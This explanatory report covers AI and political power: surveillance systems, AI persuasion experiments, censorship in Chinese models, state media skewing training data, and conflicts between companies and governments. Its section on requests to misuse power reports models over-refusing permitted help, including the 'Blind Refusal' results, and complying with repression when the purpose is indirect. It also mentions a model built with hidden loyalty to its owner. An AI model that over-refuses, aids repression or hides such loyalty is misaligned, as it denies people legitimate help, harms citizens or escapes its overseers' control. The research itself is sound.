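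The table shows whether a characteristic is present but not how severe it is. It lists boundary control for both SlimmeCheck and China's IJOP, although SlimmeCheck wrongly flagged too many foreigners' welfare applications in a test, while the IJOP helped send people to detention camps. The table has no entry for accountability erosion under the IJOP, probably because the police in Xinjiang had few independent checks to lose.

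Sania and colleagues also chose systems with enough information available in English. They looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left the safeguards that might offset those features for later work. The study therefore can't show whether democracies control dangerous systems better than autocracies do. Its evidence is strongest against the belief that such systems exist only in autocracies.

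Lavender is hard to place in a comparison of democracies and autocracies because Israel's voters can remove their government, but the people the system identified as targets live in Gaza and cannot vote in Israel. Israeli democracy offered them little protection. The same could be true of migrants, prisoners and others whom a democracy controls without giving them a vote.

### Attempts to stop surveillance in democracies

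The six systems differ more clearly in what happened after people objected. Independent evaluators tested only two, SlimmeCheck and the British vans, both in democracies. Only SlimmeCheck was formally shut down by the officials who ran it. Lavender may also be out of use, but this is unconfirmed, and the other four are still expanding.

Dutch officials had already lost a court case over a similar system. The national government had combined people's tax, benefit and other records in a programme called SyRI to look for possible fraud, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil liberties groups and a trade union sued. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to privacy, partly because nobody outside the government could check how SyRI selected people. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI.

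Amsterdam designed SlimmeCheck to be fairer and tested it before using it widely. In testing, it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, and the city later found that it performed worse than the existing procedure. Sania and colleagues think the published results made it easier for officials to abandon the project, because they could point to evidence instead of admitting a mistake.

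Police in Chicago used a computer model to list people likely to be involved in a shooting. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) found in *Predictions Put into Practice* that people on the list were no less likely to become victims than similar people not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The list seems to have given the police suspects without making anyone safer. Chicago stopped using it in 2019.

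A court victory can also be temporary. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, because the rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The force stopped using it, but could meet the judges' objection by rewriting its policies, and later started again. By 2025, 13 British forces were using facial recognition vans, and the government was paying for more.

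Flock's network in the United States has kept growing despite state law and press coverage. The company has cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Businesses and homeowners' associations own many of the cameras and may share the recordings with the police. California law forbids police to share this data with federal agencies, but the news site CalMatters reported in 2025 that some police forces were giving it to immigration authorities. Officers must record a reason for each search, but investigators found many entries too vague to audit.

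Some cities have cancelled their contracts with Flock, but drivers from those cities still pass cameras in neighbouring towns. Amsterdam's city government owned its system and could end it, whereas in the American network the company, its customers and the police can each blame someone else for misuse. Sania and colleagues conclude that a fragmented system can escape oversight just as effectively as one that a ruler controls directly. Because no one person controls the whole network, a fragmented system may weaken accountability more than it concentrates power. That could change quickly if a national government gained access to all the cameras at once.

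### The remaining need for police officers

None of these studies directly tests whether AI could replace the people who might refuse a ruler's orders. The closest evidence, from *AI-tocracy*, is that Chinese police departments were hiring fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition, and more of their new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Beraja and colleagues think the software replaced some patrols but created work for people who could interpret its results.

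A patrol officer may ignore a small offence by someone he knows, while an analyst in an office sees only a name and a match. But officers still had to make the arrests, including in Moscow and Xinjiang.

Counting staff can also exaggerate how much human restraint remains. Israel's army says that analysts check whether each target that Lavender identifies is lawful. According to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, some analysts spent only 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, even though the system was wrong about 10% of the time. If those reports are accurate, a person still approved each target but provided almost no check on the system.

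All these systems are also much narrower than the AI of 2026. They recognise a face, read a number plate or rank a list of people, but officials must read the results, write the reports and plan what to do next. Newer systems can do some of that desk work, so they might remove the jobs that facial recognition created. The purchase records in *AI-tocracy* end in 2019, before any police force could have used newer systems this way.

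## Experiments on persuasion, censorship and obedience in AI models

A ruler can use cameras and watch lists to find his opponents, and he can use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to argue with people and draft decrees. Researchers can run controlled experiments on these models by giving a model the same task thousands of times and changing one detail.

### AI against expert persuaders

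*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner who tried to change their mind, and then rated it again. The researchers assigned partners at random and did not tell participants whether theirs was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

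The human persuaders were experienced and had strong reasons to try hard. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
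|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Forty-three of the debaters received eight hours of coaching from a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but too little to rule out chance.

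The AI's lead came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the persuaders, those who made more claims changed more minds. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

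The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

Most of the effect of a single conversation faded within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people from the first three experiments for their views again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which matters because many people talk to chatbots every day.

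Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive AI could benefit governments, companies and campaigns that can afford the best systems. Even if everyone had equal access, developers could turn their market power into political influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Having many independent developers would limit this. Cheap AI advocacy could also help small charities and activists, who can't pay for professional persuaders.

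### Political censorship

A government can influence a model it doesn't own by giving orders to the developer. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require models to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. Each company has to work out how to make its model comply. Companies must also pass a security assessment and register before offering a generative AI service to the public. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

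Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American ones less than 3%. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, a Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China had imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

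The gap was much smaller for 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or general caution can't fully explain it. The Chinese model with the fewest refusals was also the only one released before the rules took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but a single model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown causation.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this more precisely by asking models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changing only the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused to do the same for Chinese cities.

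The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to help organise people, compared with 33% of requests to help express an opinion. Even when the requests supported the government, the models refused 54% of those about organising and 24% of those about expressing an opinion. Earlier research found that censors of Chinese social media similarly left much criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together. Ova's model of protest also implies that a petition drive threatens a ruler more than a complaint does.

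However, the models are cruder than those censors. They refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone, even though most of the models could tell criticism from organising when asked to classify requests. Liu and colleagues point out that rulers learn about corrupt officials and failed policies from criticism, so a model that blocks too much of it deprives the government of that information.

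Counting refusals can make a model look more open than it is. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, 23% of the political answers neither helped nor refused, compared with 2% in English. Some of these answers directed the user to official channels, for example. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that can interpret images. The newest Chinese model refused 0.1% of prompts, fewer than any non-Chinese model in the comparison. The concern is that such models answer with the state's account of events.

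American models have a milder version of the problem. The four that Liu and colleagues tested refused 23% of requests set in China and none set in a foreign democracy. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, covers more countries. According to The Cybernetic Ceviche's *Artificial Obedience*, the researchers asked ten commercial models for protest flyers and satirical poems about the leaders of ten countries, half of which prosecute people for criticising the government. Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern* quotes the Associated Press as reporting that models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the target was a restrictive government. The researchers wrote in English from Australia, where none of those governments' laws applied to them.

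### State media in training data

A government can also influence foreign models without giving anyone orders, because developers train models on text from the web. State media usually publish for free, while many independent newspapers charge readers. Censorship also removes some of the criticism that would otherwise be online.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this influence in six linked studies. They compared a public collection of training text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents shared long passages with those articles, and these matching documents outnumbered those from Chinese-language Wikipedia 41 to 1. The share was up to 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents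 came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of the material in place.

The researchers then gave an open-weight model extra training on the state's scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. Asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the model trained on the most scripted articles called China a democracy. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because recent training text influences models more strongly.

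Commercial models showed the same tendency. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. Waight and colleagues then tested 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This last result is only a correlation, but *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, reports that it held for newer models, including GPT-5.5.

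They found no evidence that governments had done this on purpose. Russia may be an exception. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated false stories from a Russian network in about a third of their answers. The paper describes a model whose developers filtered out Russian propaganda.

Small languages are especially exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, the language of most of the people tracked by China's police platform in Xinjiang. A chatbot asked about politics in Uyghur may therefore rely heavily on state media, even if an American company made it.

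### Requests to help misuse power

If AI replaces soldiers and officials, it could still refuse some of the orders that they would have refused. Some developers have written such refusals into their rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude is supposed to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's rules say its models should not be used to erode participation in civic life.

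*The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall, 2026) tested five models on 138 scenarios, such as using facial recognition to identify the organisers of protests or ending the independence of the courts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Resistance generally fell as the purpose became less explicit, and in the least direct version all five models helped almost every time. This is a serious weakness, because officials seldom describe their projects as repression. AI systems scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked their scores against human judgements.

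Anthropic has since begun using these scenarios to train and test its models, according to Free Systems, Hall's newsletter. Claude Opus 4.8 scored better than earlier versions, but training on a published test can raise a score without making a model more careful in other situations. Hall therefore wants future scenarios to stay secret.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on milder requests, many of which could be legitimate, such as seeking a licence that a competitor holds. On average, the models refused 3% of requests when the user would gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% when someone else would lose power without the user gaining it, and 24% when the user would take power from someone else. When users wanted to take power, models refused 14% of requests aimed at an individual and 41% of those aimed at a whole society. They were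 also more likely to refuse if the user claimed to be an AI agent.

The models' average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%. Models that refused more requests to help someone take power also tended to refuse more requests unrelated to power, so a high refusal rate may reflect general caution more than judgement about politics.

A model's general caution can also work against people who resist a government. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested how models respond to requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, open to justified exceptions or imposed by an illegitimate authority. Models refused 75% of these requests. They usually discussed what was wrong with the rule, but often still declined to help. Such a model might refuse to help a president cancel an election and also refuse to help citizens break his ban on protests.

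People disagree about whether models should ever refuse officials. Hall describes both sides. The case for refusal is that powerful systems need good values so that they don't become tools of repression. The case against refusal is that a request to "streamline content moderation" may be ordinary administration, and that private companies shouldn't decide which orders an elected government may carry out. The case against refusal is stronger where courts and voters can punish a government that breaks the law. In an autocracy, the model's refusal might be one of the few checks left, but the ruler can order a domestic developer to remove it.

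A model's refusal is also less independent than a soldier's, because copies of one model will probably make similar decisions, while soldiers may decide differently from one another. The developer can also retrain every copy. Hall notes that tests of a model's public version can't show what a company's leader could make a private version do. If someone had built a model to secretly serve them, these tests would also miss that hidden loyalty.

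### AI on the citizens' side

There is less experimental evidence on AI that helps citizens hold politicians to account. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true information from false. People who used ordinary internet searches improved about as much.

AI can also help people deliberate. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues asked small groups in Britain for their opinions on divisive issues. An AI drafted statements that the whole group might accept and revised them in response to criticism. Participants preferred its statements to ones written by human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. But the participants had no power to make policy, and whoever runs such a system could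 influence which compromises it proposes.

Page gives an example from Brazil, where activists launched a project in 2016 with software called Rosie. Rosie searches the expense claims of members of parliament for suspicious payments and publishes what it finds. This strengthens diagonal accountability, but only as long as the state releases the records.

### From one conversation to a whole country

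The persuasion experiments involved paid volunteers who typically talked for about 14 minutes. If 5% of a country's people had one such conversation and it moved them by 1.9 points in the long run, the national average would change by less than a tenth of a point. A campaign could have more effect just before a vote, but its rivals could use AI too. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages usually differ much more in reach than in persuasiveness. A government that controls the television channels and decides which chatbots people can use has an advantage in reach that comparing single conversations does not measure.

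Average refusal rates are also a poor measure of who can get help. A ruler needs only one capable model that complies, and can pay engineers to adapt an open-weight one. Citizens may have fewer choices. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so many people there rely on models that the government has approved. The same refusal rate could therefore hinder a ruler's opponents much more than it hinders the ruler.

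Persuasion also affects power only if people can act on their new opinions. Voters can remove a government they dislike, but people in an autocracy may dislike theirs for decades without protesting, because they don't expect anyone to join them. Models that refuse to help people organise might therefore matter more there than models that argue well. Beraja and colleagues measured whether facial recognition leads to fewer protests, but none of these experiments measured whether such refusals do.

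## Cases in which company owners and governments collided

A developer can train a model to refuse some government requests, but the government may then pressure the developer. In 2026 the American defence department tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use Claude, and Anthropic refused. In conflicts like this one, a company's economic power is directly opposed to the state's political power. Four questions apply to each case: what the owner controlled, what the state could do, who gave way, and whether a court, a parliament or the public affected the outcome.

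### The East India Company

The English East India Company came closer to being a state than almost any other company. Queen Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. Its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes there. By the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

But the directors lived in London, where they had no army, and the company kept its monopoly only as long as Parliament renewed its charter. In 1772, after a famine in Bengal and years of heavy military spending, the company ran short of cash and asked the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the following year. In return, Parliament limited the company's dividends and put a governor-general and council in charge of Bengal.

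Many members of Parliament owned shares in the East India Company, and some had made fortunes in India and used them to get elected. In 1783 the government of Charles James Fox and Lord North tried to hand control of the company to commissioners named by Parliament. The company campaigned against the bill, King George III pressed the House of Lords to reject it, and the government fell. The next prime minister, William Pitt, passed a milder law in 1784 that put a government board in charge of the company's political decisions but let the directors keep control of trade and most appointments.

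Parliament ended the East India Company's monopoly on Indian trade in 1813 and the rest of its trade in 1833. After a large rebellion in India, Parliament transferred the company's territory and army to the Crown in 1858. The shareholders lost control but kept their income, because the 1833 law guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5% a year from Indian taxes, which they received until 1874.

Parliament therefore won, but it took 19 years to gain supervision of the company's government in India and 93 years to take it over. Its victory made the company accountable to London but did little for the people the company ruled. They could not vote for Parliament, so no one became accountable to them.

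The East India Company's soldiers were thousands of miles from the politicians who could revoke its charter, and they might have refused to fight the British state even if they had been closer. An AI company that ran automated weapons or essential computer networks in its own country would have neither weakness.

### Yukos

In 1995 the Russian government, short of money, let a few bankers acquire large state companies cheaply. Several of them then helped pay for President Boris Yeltsin's re-election campaign. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank got most of the oil company Yukos for about $300 million. By 2003 Yukos produced about a fifth of Russia's oil, and Khodorkovsky was the richest person in the country. He funded opposition parties, lobbied members of parliament against higher oil taxes and discussed selling a large stake to an American oil company.

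Vladimir Putin, who became president in 2000, had reportedly told the new magnates that they could keep their property if they stayed out of politics. In October 2003 armed agents arrested Khodorkovsky on his plane in Siberia. The tax authorities then demanded more than $27 billion from Yukos. To collect it, the state auctioned the company's main production unit in December 2004. An unknown firm won, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that firm within days. Khodorkovsky stayed in prison until Putin pardoned him in 2013.

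Neither Russia's courts nor its parliament slowed this. Many Russians also resented how the magnates had got rich, so Putin lost little support by arresting one. The European Court of Human Rights did find that Russia had violated Yukos's rights, but found no proof of a political motive. In 2014 arbitrators in The Hague awarded the main shareholders $50 billion, which Russia has refused to pay.

Yukos, like other Russian oil companies, had used regional tax havens to lower its taxes. This gave the state a legal reason to attack any of their owners at any time, and it chose Khodorkovsky, who had gone into politics. He could not move his oil fields abroad, and he exported much of his oil through state-owned pipelines. He could use his money to buy influence over individual politicians, but not to protect himself from the police.

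Putin's victory moved power from a company owner to a government official. Rosneft became Russia's largest oil producer, and the other magnates could see what happened to owners who funded the opposition. This fits Andersen and Ross's finding that oil hindered democracy only after governments had taken over the oil industry.

### Ant Group

Ant Group ran Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users in China. It also arranged loans worth about 1.7 trillion yuan (roughly $250 billion) but kept only about 2% of that lending on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had failed to repay. In November 2020 Ant planned to sell shares worth more than $34 billion, which would have been the largest share sale in history.

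On 24 October 2020, Ant Group's founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech in Shanghai in which he criticised financial regulators and accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange stopped Ant's planned share sale the next day. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. Ant agreed to reorganise under the central bank's supervision, and in January 2023 Ma gave up control of the company, cutting his share of the votes from more than 50% to about 6%.

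The government disciplined other technology companies too. It fined Alibaba, the online retailer that Ma had also founded, 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power, and fined the taxi app Didi 8 billion yuan over its handling of data. It banned companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit, which nearly wiped out the industry within months.

Regulators in a democracy might also have objected to Ant's lending, but Ant could have challenged them in court, and journalists could have asked whether the speech had influenced the decision. In China, no court or legislature examined the government's reasons, and state media supported the campaign.

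The campaign hurt the government too. Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value, and officials later tried to reassure investors. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping met business leaders, including Ma, and Alibaba is now one of China's main AI developers. The government needs such companies to compete with the United States, which gives their owners some protection as long as officials continue to see them as useful.

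### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Their dispute began that autumn. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of it.

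The Department wanted Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to direct weapons and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. A Pentagon spokesman said the Department had no interest in mass surveillance, which he called illegal, or in weapons that work without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The public argument was therefore mostly about whether a supplier or the government should set the limits.

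On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the military needed it.

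Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to defence. Several agencies cut off Claude within hours. The ban on contractors threatened Anthropic more than the loss of its government work. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried, and it estimated that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

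The Department kept negotiating. On 4 March, two days after writing a memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, an under secretary told the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "we are very close here".

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two different laws.

| Date in 2026 | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
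|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Suspended the government's measures | |
| 8 April | | Refused to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | Ruled the measures illegal | |
| 25 September | | Upheld the designation under the second law, by 2 votes to 1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | | The government opposed a rehearing |

Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with the company. Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude, and it can't change or switch off a model after delivery, so it had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions in its contract.

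The government replied that Anthropic could still alter a future model before delivering it. The appeals court in Washington was more receptive to this argument. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised. The two judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but they held that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In a dissent quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covered.

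In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a think tank aligned with Trump argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that an essential supplier shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses. A general who relies on a system needs to know it will work. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the court's majority turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor.

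For now, the Department can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the Department. Other agencies can use Claude, and Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's unrelated business with contractors. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full appeals court will take the case, because it has overturned three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

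Neither side has given way on the two restrictions. Without the courts' intervention, Anthropic might have lost many of its customers within weeks, but the courts have not decided whether the military may use AI for the purposes Anthropic objected to. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal around the time Anthropic lost its place. A supplier that is easy to replace has little leverage, like an easily replaced supporter in selectorate theory.

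Anthropic had more leverage where it was harder to replace. In April it offered the government early access to Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, had begun using it. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would seek such help from a company it considered an intolerable risk.

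### Elon Musk inside and outside the government

Elon Musk had far more money than Anthropic, and for a few months he also had a role in the government. He spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Trump. On his first day back in office, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Musk led in practice. Its staff gained access to payment and personnel systems across the government, helped dismantle the American foreign aid agency and pushed other agencies to dismiss thousands of employees.

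It was hard to hold Musk accountable for any of this. Voters had not elected him, the Senate had not confirmed him, and the White House told a court that he was only an adviser with no authority to make decisions. Some of the agencies that lost staff regulated his companies. Judges blocked parts of DOGE's work, including, for a time, its access to Treasury payment systems, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court let it see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued.

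The arrangement ended because Musk and Trump fell out. Musk left at the end of May 2025 and attacked Trump's main tax and spending bill. On 5 June Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX, his rocket company, would retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts to the International Space Station, but he withdrew the threat within hours. Tesla, his car company, lost about 14% of its market value that day. Congress passed the bill, which ended a tax credit for electric car buyers.

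Musk lost on policy, but Trump did not carry out his threat to cancel Musk's government contracts. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and decided that most were vital to the military and NASA. The American government had no quick substitute for SpaceX's rockets, whereas Russia could keep pumping Yukos's oil without Khodorkovsky. SpaceX, in turn, relied on government contracts for much of its income.

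Musk announced a new political party in July 2025 but soon dropped the idea and returned to funding Republicans. In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, his AI company, so a single firm now offers the government rockets, satellite internet and AI models. This range makes the firm harder to replace than a company that sells only a chatbot.

DOGE also shows the limits of converting wealth into political power. Musk's money helped him gain influence inside the state within months, but he depended on the president's goodwill to keep it. His influence on policy faded when he lost Trump's support, without any court or legislature removing him. His contracts survived because the government needed what he sold.

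### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would regulate them. They gave mainly to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The two largest AI super PAC networks opposed each other. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light national rules in place of state laws. Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, wants stricter rules.

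NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives most of the totals in the table. The results are early counts, and two of Leading the Future's races are still undecided.

| Spender | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates elected |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 candidates elected |
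| Fairshake (cryptocurrency industry) | $166 million | Lost most of its competitive races |
| Elon Musk | More than $445 million | Republicans he backed lost nearly every statewide race in Texas |

Leading the Future's high success rate is misleading because many of its candidates held safe seats and would likely have won without its money. Close races are more informative. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted AI and cryptocurrency money together and found that the side it supported lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. The committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

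The biggest surprise was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The Republican senator Darline Graham lost there after committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million on her, depending on the count. In Texas, Musk spent roughly $224 million, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

Voters' dislike of AI may have contributed to the defeats of industry-backed candidates. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, and several Democrats campaigned against data centres. But voters nationally also swung to the Democrats, who won control of Congress, and most of the candidates the industry backed in competitive races were Republicans. Those who lost might have lost by as much or more without the industry's money.

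The clearest success for campaign spending was the defeat of Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent $8 million to oppose him, and he lost the June primary to choose his party's candidate for a seat in Congress. Even this case is ambiguous, because Public First spent $15 million to help him. Two other legislators who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats with Public First's support.

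The industry seems to have noticed that its support could hurt a candidate. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis of election records by the news site The Intercept, which found that by late October the two AI networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Brockman also withdrew from a further $25 million donation in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which credits the *New York Times*.

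AI money may have more influence than election results suggest. The industry could afford to spend far more. Leading the Future's $54 million is less than 0.01% of the $660 billion that the OECD forecasts the five largest American technology companies will invest in 2026. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might also decide not to propose a similar law, which would be a success for the committee.

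Public First's spending raises a related problem because Anthropic, though it asks for stricter regulation, is also using money from AI to influence who writes the rules. Competition between the two networks gives voters some protection, as in the model in *Polarization by Design*, but that protection would disappear if the companies agreed on what they wanted.

### Why states usually win open conflicts

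States won these conflicts more often than owners did, but at very different speeds.

| Owner | How quickly the state acted | What the owner kept |
|---|---|---|
| East India Company | 19 years from its tax rights to government supervision | Dividends until 1874 |
| Khodorkovsky | 14 months from his arrest to the sale of Yukos's main unit | A small part of his fortune |
| Ma | 10 days from his speech to the halt of Ant's share sale | Some of his shares, but not control |
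| Anthropic | 3 days from ultimatum to sanctions, then 27 days until a judge suspended them | Both restrictions and most of its business |

Owners are vulnerable to the state because they rely on it to protect their property. Khodorkovsky owned Yukos only as long as Russian courts said he did, and Ma could sell shares only on exchanges that the government supervised. The state also has police, and none of the modern owners had an armed force of their own.

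Courts explain much of the difference in speed. The American government moved against Anthropic almost as fast as the Chinese government moved against Ant, and its measures could have done similar damage. Anthropic was better protected because a judge could suspend the measures within a month and officials mostly obeyed her. This protection is weaker than it may seem, because two courts reached opposite results in the same dispute under similar laws. It also depends on horizontal accountability, which V-Dem's scores suggest is declining in the United States.

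Britain's Parliament moved slowly for a different reason. The company's shareholders had influence over the people who were supposed to control it. Pitt succeeded where Fox had failed partly because he offered the directors a better deal. A democracy gives owners legal ways to defend themselves against both an abusive president and a reasonable regulator.

The main exception to the state's advantage is an owner who supplies something the government can't get elsewhere. SpaceX kept its contracts for this reason. By late 2026 several companies offered AI models of similar quality, which weakened each company's position against the government. If one developer gained a long lead, or if agencies built their work around a single model, punishing that developer might be as hard for a president as canceling SpaceX's launches.

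The state's victories also had different effects on accountability. Parliament became somewhat more accountable for India, at least to British voters, when it took control of the East India Company, but Putin's takeover of Yukos made him less accountable to anyone.

### Alliances and quiet influence

Owners and rulers often have no reason to fight. For most of its history the East India Company paid the British government taxes and lent it money, and the government protected its monopoly. Russian magnates who stayed out of politics kept their fortunes and often won state contracts. The Chinese police and the facial recognition companies that Beraja and colleagues studied also benefited each other.

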